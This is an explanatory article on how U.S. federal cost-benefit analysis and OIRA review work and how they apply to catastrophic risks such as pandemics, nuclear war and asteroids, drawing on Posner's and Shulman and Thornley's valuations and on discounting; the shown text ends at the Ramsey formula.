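# Cost-benefit analysis and catastrophic risk policy in the United States

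## How federal cost-benefit analysis works and what counts as a catastrophic risk

Cost-benefit analysis means estimating a policy's good and bad effects in money and comparing the totals. Federal documents also use the name "benefit-cost analysis". Since 1981 presidents of both parties have required federal agencies to carry it out before issuing major regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, checks the results.

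Federal agencies have applied cost-benefit analysis to car safety and air quality for decades. They have seldom applied it to catastrophic risks, which threaten harm on a scale far beyond ordinary disasters. Examples include nuclear war, a very severe pandemic and a large asteroid strike. Phillips-Robins (2022) wrote in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorist attacks or regulating hostile artificial intelligence. Scholars disagree about why this gap exists and how to close it.

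### From proposal to courtroom

A regulation begins inside an agency. According to Phillips-Robins, about a third of regulations carry out an explicit instruction from Congress, and most of the others are routine updates of earlier rules. The legal scholar Michael Livermore (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that OIRA has very little influence over which problems an agency takes up.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's "open banking" rule shows the usual sequence. In October 2024 the Bureau issued a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, that required banks to share a customer's account data with other companies when the customer authorized it, and generally barred them from charging for this. After the change of administration, the Bureau decided to start again. In August 2025 it published an advance notice, a preliminary request for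 comments, on questions including whether banks should be able to charge reasonable fees. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* reports that the Bureau sent OIRA a draft of the new proposal in 2026.

Agency staff write the cost-benefit analysis while they draft the rule. They set out the alternatives, including not regulating, and estimate the costs and benefits of each, in dollars where they can. The White House budget office gives guidance on how to do this in Circular A-4. For an open banking rule, the expense of running secure data connections would count as a cost, and any gain to customers from stronger competition would count as a benefit.

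OIRA then reviews the draft and the analysis together, but only for "significant" rules. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines a rule as "economically significant" if it will have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or will materially harm such things as jobs, the environment or public health. OIRA's staff consult other agencies and press for changes, and they can delay or reject a rule. A review should ordinarily end within 90 days, and *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that reviews take about two and a half months.

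After OIRA finishes its review, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the public can comment. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, allows at least 30 days for comments in most cases. The agency considers the comments, revises the rule and its analysis, and sends the final version back to OIRA for a second review before publishing it.

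Opponents can then sue. Under the Act, courts set aside rules that they find "arbitrary or capricious", and the cost-benefit analysis is part of the record that judges read. Chen (2017), in *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, traces how far judges have gone in reviewing these analyses. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that required companies to include large shareholders' board candidates in their annual proxy statements. The court held that the Commission had too little evidence that the rule would improve boards and raise shareholder value. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost before regulating power plants under a clause that allowed "appropriate and necessary" regulation, but it did not require a formal cost-benefit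 analysis.

Some statutes forbid agencies from weighing costs against benefits. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards. Chen thinks that, under existing doctrine, judges can at most require an agency to show that some defensible set of numbers would make its rule rational.

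### Net benefits and expected value

The expected value of an uncertain outcome is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for example, that the chemical plants in one industry together face a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would do $5 billion of harm. The expected loss is $50 million a year. Rule A would require better valves, cost $20 million a year, and halve the chance of an accident. Rule B would require rebuilt plants, cost $45 million a year, and cut the chance by four fifths.

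| Option | Yearly cost | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit | Net benefit if the chance is really 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Rule A | $20 million | $25 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Rule B | $45 million | $40 million | −$5 million | $35 million |

Net benefits are benefits minus costs, and an agency that maximizes them chooses Rule A. Rule B prevents more harm, but it costs $25 million more than Rule A and adds only $15 million in benefits. The last column changes only the yearly chance of an accident, to 1 in 50, which makes Rule B the best choice. Agencies may be able to use past records to determine the right probability for a common type of accident, but no such records exist for an event that has never happened. Much of the methodological argument about catastrophic risk starts from this lack of records.

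Cost-effectiveness analysis is less demanding. Congress or the agency sets a target in advance, and analysts look for the cheapest way to meet it. If the target were an accident chance of no more than 1 in 500 a year, Rule B would be the choice because no other option meets it, even though its costs exceed its benefits by $5 million a year at the original odds. Agencies may use either kind of analysis under the current framework, but only cost-benefit analysis shows whether meeting the target is worth the cost.

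The $5 billion in the example would include a dollar value for deaths. Agencies calculate it using the value of a statistical life, which is the value of preventing one expected death. Economists derive that figure from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Agencies also reduce later costs and benefits by an annual percentage called the discount rate.

### The executive orders

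Congress asked for comparisons of costs and benefits well before presidents did. The Flood Control Act of 1936 supported federal flood works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs. Chen notes that the Army Corps of Engineers was analyzing its projects this way by the mid-1940s.

Ronald Reagan made the cost-benefit test general in February 1981 with Executive Order 12291. He told agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society "outweigh" the potential costs, to choose the objectives with the greatest net benefits, and to reach each objective at the least net cost. The order also told agencies to set their regulatory priorities to maximize aggregate net benefits. This matters for catastrophic risk because it meant that, on paper, cost-benefit reasoning was to guide which problems agencies addressed as well as how they designed each rule.

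Bill Clinton replaced that order with Executive Order 12866 in September 1993. (Phillips-Robins mistakenly calls Executive Order 12866 "Reagan-era".) Clinton's order asks for a reasoned determination that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs, a softer word than Reagan's, and acknowledges that some effects are hard to quantify. Agencies must still choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group critical of cost-benefit analysis, considers the order much closer to Reagan's than to the earlier orders of Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter. The order also provides for annual priority-setting meetings and requires agencies to report their plans to OIRA, but Phillips-Robins says these requirements have little practical effect.

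Barack Obama reaffirmed Clinton's principles in Executive Order 13563 of January 2011. The order, published in the Federal Register (2011), directs agencies to consider benefits and costs "both quantitative and qualitative". Joe Biden went further in 2023 with Executive Order 14094, and his budget office then substantially revised Circular A-4. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records, and in February 2025 the budget office reinstated the earlier version of the circular.

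### The rules in force in late 2026

Clinton's Executive Order 12866 is still the basis for regulatory review. OIRA was listing its pending reviews under the order on September 8, 2026. The White House's list of budget-office memoranda, which runs to June 2026, includes none on regulatory review after October 2025. Trump has nonetheless changed much of the policy surrounding the order.

His Executive Order 14192, issued days after he returned to office, requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it issues a new one. It also caps the net total cost, so an agency can offset the cost of new rules with savings from repeals. The Week's *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken* describes the cap less exactly, as a demand that new regulations have no cost. Neither limit considers benefits. In the chemical plant example, an agency that wanted Rule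 A would have to find ten rules to repeal and $20 million of savings, even though the rule's benefits exceed its costs. Livermore made a similar criticism of the orders from Trump's first term, which required two repeals for each new rule and contained no language to protect net benefits.

It is harder to tell how strictly the administration enforces the ten-for-one ratio. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* observes that the White House has recently celebrated individual repeals and cost savings without showing that agencies meet the requirement. In July 2026, a White House official said the government expected to meet the goal that year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. The regulatory agenda published that month listed 702 planned repeals.

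Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, extended OIRA's regulatory review to independent agencies. Earlier presidents had left these agencies, whose heads they could not freely dismiss, out of the process. The agencies must now send OIRA all their significant proposed and final rules (Federal Register, 2025). The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the order by ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), the decision extends to other commissions, and the president can now remove an agency head who refuses to submit to OIRA. One of those commissions is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the White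 House has gained a say over nuclear safety rules, which address one of the older sources of catastrophic risk.

Repealing a rule is easier than issuing a new one. In October 2025 OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal argument instead of economic analysis, and to skip public comment where they consider a rule "facially unlawful". He promised to review such repeals within 14 days and other deregulatory actions within 28. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that economic analysis "appears to be taking a back seat" to legal analysis, even though Trump kept and extended Clinton's order. Some agencies have also narrowed public comment. In August 2026 the Small Business Administration stopped inviting comment on loan, grant and contract rules that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts, ending a practice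 of more than fifty years (Mondaq, *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice And Comment Procedures*).

### What counts as catastrophic

Authors set very different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. Phillips-Robins cites one scholar's suggestion that a disaster killing ten million people would qualify and one killing ten thousand would not. He himself reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions. Some advocates of greater government spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters use the highest threshold, five billion deaths, which is more than half of everyone now alive. Livermore gives no number but defines a catastrophic risk as one that puts an extremely large number of people in harm's way and threatens the continued viability of "human development, modern civilization, or humankind".

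Whether Covid-19 counts as a catastrophic risk depends on the definition. In 2022, Phillips-Robins put its death toll at about 22 million, which is above the ten-million threshold and, by a smaller margin, his own, but far below five billion. The pandemic did not threaten the survival of civilization, so on a strict reading it fails Livermore's test, although he uses it to illustrate how badly American government prepares for such risks.

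The threshold also affects what kind of evidence an analyst can use. Several pandemics and wars have each killed more than ten million people in the past century or so, which is enough to estimate at least a rough frequency. No event has killed five billion, so an estimate at that level has to rest on models and expert judgment. Analysts can infer little about one threshold from a probability computed for another.

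Existential risk is a narrower category that covers only risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would be a catastrophe by most of these definitions, but the survivors could rebuild. Some researchers concentrate on existential risks because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Phillips-Robins finds their argument at least plausible, but he treats the two categories together because, he argues, policies against catastrophe will generally guard against extinction too.

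Federal law distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which excludes a permanent collapse that some people survive. The same 2022 legislation, as quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Congress did not specify a number of deaths for either term.

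### Method or procedure

Agencies rarely analyze catastrophic risks, and one explanation is that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to them. Discounting can shrink the present value of harm from a distant disaster to almost nothing, a value derived from small individual risks may not fit the loss of a whole population, and the probabilities are often little better than guesses. Livermore accepts that the method needs work, but he holds that the main barriers are "procedural, rather than methodological". Agencies choose what to work on and OIRA reviews what they send, so a catastrophic risk that no agency takes up is never analyzed.

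Richard Murphy reviewed Livermore's essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He is somewhat skeptical of formal cost-benefit analysis but thinks the proposal is worth trying. He suggests that the best measures might be so obviously beneficial that the methodological problems would not matter. Phillips-Robins wants new guidance on how to analyze extreme risks and a requirement that agencies report on them.

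The disagreement is about what would happen if an agency did take up such a risk. Livermore believes that steps already available would pass a cost-benefit test under current methods. If so, the government mainly lacks someone whose job is to look for them. But if the result changes with every change in an uncertain probability, as the choice between Rule A and Rule B did, officials could not rely on the analyses that a new procedure would produce.

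## Putting a money value on preventing a catastrophe

Deaths account for most of the harm in a catastrophe, so an agency analyzing one would need to put a money value on very large numbers of lives. Agencies already use a money value for lives when they analyze ordinary rules. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, extended that value to human extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). More recently, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley used it in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

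### The value of a statistical life

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the value of a statistical life with a hypothetical survey. A researcher asks 100,000 people what each would pay to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, that reduction would prevent one death in the group. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total, which is the value of a statistical life. This value is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

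The same addition works for a whole country. In a review of the EPA's 2010 paper on the subject, the agency's science advisers gave the example of reducing the average American's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million. Across 310 million people, that saves 310 statistical lives, worth $3.1 billion at $10 million each.

American agencies rely mainly on wage data rather than surveys. Kysar, a critic of the method, describes it in *As the VSL Turns* (2011). Economists take large data sets on jobs and occupational risk, control for education, industry, region and other factors that affect pay, and treat the remaining pay difference as the price of the extra danger. If roofers earned $1,000 a year more than otherwise similar workers and faced an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, the implied value of a statistical life would be $10 million. Economists make the same calculation from purchases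 of products such as smoke alarms, bicycle helmets and airbags.

Circular A-4 cites studies with values from $1 million to $10 million for a statistical life but does not tell agencies which to use, so each agency picks its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates online, now gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The health department uses $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026). It raises these values each year as real incomes grow, so its central figure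 for 2035 is $15.6 million. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a distribution fitted to published estimates, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million.

The choice of valuation method can decide whether a rule passes. Livermore (2014) notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence* that estimates of what life-saving rules are worth can differ tenfold. He credits the EPA more than OIRA with developing the methods now in use.

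In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA said that its dollar estimates of the health benefits of cleaner air had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. It stopped producing them while it considers other techniques, but will still report the cuts in emissions, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports a lung specialist's worry about the effects on health. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* objects that agencies under successive administrations had broadly agreed on how to value reductions in the risk of death. The EPA's reason would count even more heavily against putting a dollar value on preventing catastrophes, because researchers have studied deaths from air pollution for decades but have no record of a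 pandemic that killed billions.

### Posner's *Catastrophe*

Posner examined four risks: a large asteroid strike, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and a bioterrorist attack. He argued that governments were doing too little about all four, and that simple cost-benefit analysis could show this even with very rough numbers. The legal scholar Edward Parson checked those numbers in a long review, *The Big One* (Parson, 2007).

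Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. He doubled the roughly 6 billion people then alive to account for future people who would never live, then multiplied by $50,000 a life. The $50,000 is far below any agency's figure because Posner cut the value of life as much as a hundredfold when the yearly probability of death was less than 1 in a million.

Parson rejects this reduction. Posner pointed out that the wage and purchase studies do not cover such small risks, but that is no reason to think people value them less. He also argued that people ignore tiny risks. They often do, but they tend to overestimate tiny risks that they dread or cannot control, and many people would see the end of the world that way. The reduction also means that, on Posner's figures, killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing everyone. For a smaller asteroid that would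 kill 1.5 billion people, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 250,000, he returned to a normal value of $2 million a life and got a cost of $3 quadrillion.

To judge whether governments were spending enough on a risk, Posner divided their yearly spending on it by the loss if it happened. The result is the yearly probability at which, by his rule of thumb, that spending would be about right. For the smaller asteroid, dividing $4 million a year by $3 quadrillion gives roughly 1 in 800 million. Astronomers think the strike is about 3,000 times more likely than that, so he concluded that governments should spend more.

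This comparison leaves out what extra money would achieve. Parson observes that the right amount to spend on preventing a catastrophe would be zero if no available measure could make it less likely, however large the loss, and small if a cheap measure could eliminate the risk. He still finds the case for spending on asteroids persuasive, because astronomers can estimate the odds from past impacts and new telescopes would clearly help.

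#### The particle accelerator

Posner's accelerator case concerned a collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up in 2000. A few people feared that its collisions might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert all the matter they touched and shrink the Earth to a ball about 100 meters across. Most physicists thought this practically impossible. Two teams calculated upper limits on the probability, partly from the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The team at CERN, the European laboratory, put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year. Brookhaven's main figure was 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion.

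Posner used 1 in 10 million, a figure between CERN's limit and the one in an early Brookhaven draft. He assumed that the collider would run for ten years and produce $250 million of benefits a year, and he discounted at 3%.

| Item | Present value |
|---|---|
| Benefits of the research | $2.1 billion |
| Cost of the collider | −$1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from destroying the Earth | −$0.5 billion |
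| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion |

The collider narrowly fails the test. Parson shows how easily the result changes. With CERN's limit on the probability of disaster, the expected loss falls from $500 million to $10 million and the collider passes. With the lowest Brookhaven figure, the expected loss is $10,000. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider is not worth building even with no risk. Valuing a life at $2 million instead of $50,000 multiplies the expected loss by 40, which would eliminate the collider's net benefit even with CERN's limit. Posner also treated an upper limit on the probability as a best guess.

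#### Whether Posner used one method

Posner applied his method differently across the four risks. He valued a life at $50,000, $2 million or $7 million, depending on the case. His climate catastrophe was a permanent loss of 20% of economic output, far short of the end of civilization. He estimated its cost and recommended an emissions tax, but did not compare the tax's costs with its benefits. For bioterrorism, he imagined 100 million American deaths and a loss of $1 quadrillion, then argued for limits on scientific and civil liberties without putting a money value on those liberties.

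Parson agrees with Posner that all four risks deserve more attention, but he thinks the conclusions rest on a separate argument for each risk, not on a common framework. He does not think the possibility of an extreme outcome alone should rule out cost-benefit analysis. He thinks the method suits asteroids and climate change because those decisions are mainly about how much to pay for safety. Accelerators and bioterrorism raise questions about how much a society values knowledge, privacy and freedom, and he considers individual willingness to pay "utterly inadequate" for answering them.

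### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures and ask how much the spending would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, a step that Posner left out. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, steps to reduce the danger of nuclear war, research on AI safety, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would test waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens.

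The measures would cost $319.6 billion over ten years. Continuing the pandemic program in Joe Biden's 2023 budget proposal would cost $176.4 billion, and the observatory would cost $122.4 billion. The nuclear and AI measures would get up to $10 billion each, and the body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention would get less than $1 billion. The paper rounds the total up to $400 billion.

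| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe | Assumed | 0.1 percentage points |
| Each American's chance of dying if one occurs | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion | 5/9 |
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9, rounded down | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
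| Value today | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Cost | Rounded up | $400 billion |

The fraction 5/9 is a minimum, because the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035 and a global catastrophe could kill more than 5 billion. The $7 million is the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021. Shulman and Thornley use OIRA's higher discount rate, 7%, and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and the risk falls only at the end. Even so, the package is worth $246 billion more than it costs. Each American would pay about $1,200 for a reduction in risk worth almost $2,000.

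The benefit rises in proportion to the reduction in risk. Lowering the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $400 billion package pays for itself if it lowers that risk by about 0.062 points. At the unrounded cost of $319.6 billion, about 0.05 points would be enough.

Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. That change alone raises the benefits to $3.2 trillion, about eight times the cost. If they also use the Transportation Department's main 2021 value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Counting only those people lowers the base figure from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

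Health economists often value treatments by the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the patient's health. At $100,000 for each such year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, only slightly above the cost. At the older and still common threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be about half that, and the package as a whole would not be worth its cost on the cautious assumptions. They argue that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and that its users never adjusted it for inflation or rising incomes.

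### Where the risk estimates come from

The baseline risk of catastrophe, which is not in the table, limits how much good the package can do. Shulman and Thornley take it mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. His estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% in each decade if the risk is constant.

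The nuclear figure also assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people. By one estimate, famine after a war between the United States and Russia would be expected to kill 5.5 billion, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some scientists doubt that the effect on the climate would be so severe. Shulman himself expects a lower toll, though still in the billions, so some of the wars counted in the 5% would probably kill fewer than 5 billion people. The pandemic figure errs on the low side, because Ord's 3% excludes an engineered pandemic that killed 5 billion people but left survivors who rebuilt.

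Shulman and Thornley point to near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and other forecasts instead of past frequencies. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, gave a 7.6% chance that before 2100 an engineered pathogen would help cut the world's population by at least 10% within a five-year period. Speculative estimates can be too low as easily as too high, but people who study catastrophes professionally probably chose the subject because they already thought the danger serious, which may push published estimates upward.

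The package could still break even with a fair amount of this kind of error. To do so, it must remove about one thirtieth of a 1.85% risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, it would have to remove a third, which is a lot to expect from one country's spending. If the true risk were a thirtieth as large, even eliminating it would barely cover the $400 billion cost.

### How much the package would reduce the risk

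Shulman and Thornley give very little support for the reduction of 0.1 points. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that match the available evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but gives no new reason to believe it. They say they lack the space for a full defense, and they do not divide the reduction among the measures. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how the nuclear proposals would affect the risk of war.

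Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures, which they estimate would cost about $30 billion a year. One estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. They think a reduction of that size would be easy. They also note that the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and that the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

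This argument covers more than nine tenths of the package's cost, and an agency could make it using ordinary records, without forecasting an unprecedented event. However, the margin is thin, and the paper again does not show how much the measures would reduce the risk. The argument also relies on the threat of another Covid-19 to justify the spending, but the five-billion threshold excludes such an event.

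### The last dollar spent

A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its measures would fail on their own. An economist would ask whether the last dollar spent on each measure brings at least a dollar of benefit. On the cautious assumptions, the package's benefits are only 1.6 times its costs, so a few very good measures could be offsetting others whose costs exceed their benefits.

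The costs and risks are also distributed very unevenly. At the values in the table, a $10 billion measure needs to lower the ten-year risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points to pay for itself. The pandemic measures cost about $300 billion and need to lower it by about 0.046 percentage points if preventing a global catastrophe is their only benefit. Ord's 3% estimate for engineered pandemics is about 0.3% a decade, so the measures would have to remove about 15% of that risk. The case for the most expensive measures therefore depends on the benefits of preventing smaller pandemics as well.

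Measures can also reduce one another's value. In an invented example from Shulman and Thornley, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and the observatory would halve the second, so either one alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. Once the observatory exists, though, safer research would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley use the example to argue that spending on existential risk has diminishing returns, but the same reasoning applies to their own package.

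Under the paper's less cautious assumptions, much weaker measures could be worth funding. If the package as a whole returned 20 times its cost, a measure with a return several times lower than the average could still be worth more than it cost. A government would still want separate estimates before committing $122 billion to a monitoring network, since a smaller network might deliver most of the benefit.

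### Small personal risks and mass death

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, and it may not be the right value for billions of deaths. The size of the risk is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley than it was for Posner. Their reduction of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 1 in 18,000 a year for each American, which is between the 1 in 100,000 in the EPA's hypothetical survey and the 1 in 10,000 that researchers often use.

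A greater difficulty is that the victims of a catastrophe would die together. A roofer who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay expects his family, town and country to outlast him. Wage studies don't measure what he would pay to prevent all of them from dying at once. The calculation also leaves out survivors' suffering and the loss of institutions, so it probably understates the harm.

Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. They cite recommendations by the EPA in 2010 and the British Treasury in 2003 to place a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant. Regulators have lately moved toward a single value. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance for its analysts to test the effect of valuing children's lives at twice the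 adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because the evidence came from only four surveys, and returned to one value for all ages. The main calculation does not rely on a special value for catastrophic deaths, which would need much better evidence than anyone has yet gathered.

Parson's objection that money cannot measure liberty or the pursuit of knowledge applies to only a small part of this package. Most of the $400 billion would pay for vaccines, equipment and monitoring, and Parson thought cost-benefit analysis could handle decisions about this kind of spending on safety. His objection would apply to strict limits on biological research.

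### Whether foreigners count

Reducing the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average. The 181,500 Americans among them are less than 4%. Counting the other lives, even at a small fraction of the value given to American lives, would greatly increase the benefits.

Federal practice on counting effects abroad is unsettled. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is back in force, tells agencies to focus on effects on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The health department's *Regulatory Analysis* page (HHS) lists a 2021 supplement on assessing international effects. Shulman and Thornley think there is a good case for counting foreigners, both because their lives matter morally and because the Biden administration counted harm to them in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide.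 But they leave foreign lives out of the main calculation, so a reader who rejects global accounting can still accept the result.

Other countries could also share the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would gain $646 billion in benefits, so it should not fund the measure alone, but if allies paid $400 billion, the benefits would exceed its $600 billion share. However, each ally would be tempted to let the others pay, because it would be safer whether or not it contributed. Their $400 billion package avoids this problem because, by their estimates, it is worth funding even if no other country helps.

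### Why not count all future generations

Shulman and Thornley address much of their argument to longtermists, people who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. Many longtermists think that the loss of all future generations would outweigh almost everything else. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to ask governments to base policy on that view, though they both want governments to do more to prevent extinction.

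Their reason is that if the whole future is at stake, even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. A government that took this seriously might build self-sustaining underground colonies, pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky research, raise taxes steeply and cut Social Security. Voters would not support such a government for long. Agencies already use cost-benefit analysis, which would have people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

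Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this compromise. Governments now spend so little on catastrophes that the best measures for saving present lives are often also the best for preventing extinction, and further measures would cost more and achieve less. They do not estimate the gap between the compromise and the policy longtermists would prefer, and their main illustration is a graph they describe as not to scale. Even a small gap would matter greatly to someone who thinks the future is almost infinitely valuable. They respond mainly on political grounds, arguing that longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences and that a public that feared extreme demands might refuse to work with them at all.

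Some measures, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization, would do little for people alive today. For these, Shulman and Thornley would add what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The Justice Department did something similar in a 2010 rule on access for disabled people, noting that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who did not use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each for others' access. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

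Nobody knows whether they would give that much. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that left some survivors, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The researchers measured moral judgments and did not ask anyone to pay.

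## Discounting and the interests of future generations

Shulman and Thornley assumed a discount rate of 7%, which roughly halves the value of a benefit ten years away. Over several centuries, even a much lower rate can reduce the cost of almost any disaster to a trivial sum. Analysts discount for several reasons, some of which do not hold when the harm is the collapse of civilization or human extinction.

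### Present value

The present value of a future sum is the amount that would grow into it if someone invested it today at the discount rate. For a sum F that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r, the formula is:

PV = F ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Livermore gives the example of a $1 trillion harm 500 years from now. At a 5% annual discount rate, the harm has a present value of a little over $25, because a dollar growing at 5% a year would become about $39 billion in that time.

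| Discount rate | Present value of a $1 trillion harm in 500 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | $25 |
| 2% | $50 million |
| 1% | $6.9 billion |

A cost-benefit analysis that used a 5% discount rate would reject a measure certain to prevent the harm if it cost $30 today, while one that used a 1% rate would accept the same measure at $6 billion.

### Why analysts discount

One reason to discount is the return on capital. Money spent on safety today could be invested instead, and the proceeds might later buy more safety than the original sum would have. On this view, the discount rate should match the return society gives up. That return is hard to measure. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) noted that the data on capital and its income are imperfect, and that even a precise figure could misstate the true cost to society because of taxes, market power, unpriced harms such as pollution, and the extra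 return investors demand for bearing risk.

Analysts also expect later generations to be richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today, and an extra dollar will benefit them less.

A third reason for discounting is impatience. Most people would rather have a benefit now than the same benefit later, even if they expect to be no richer by then. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, has published the objection that this preference applies only within a lifetime: "No one is impatiently waiting to be born."

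Finally, there may be nobody left to enjoy the benefit. British guidance on public spending allows for the risk of an event "so devastating that all returns from policies, programmes or projects are eliminated", a definition quoted by LawAI, a legal research group.

This last reason supports only a low discount rate. Shulman and Thornley's starting estimate, a 17% risk of catastrophe over a century, is equivalent to about 0.19% a year. At that rate, Livermore's distant harm has a present value of about $390 billion. Even 0.19% is probably too high for this purpose, because some of those catastrophes would leave survivors who could still benefit from earlier policies.

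### The Ramsey formula

Economists often combine growth, impatience and the risk of extinction in a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

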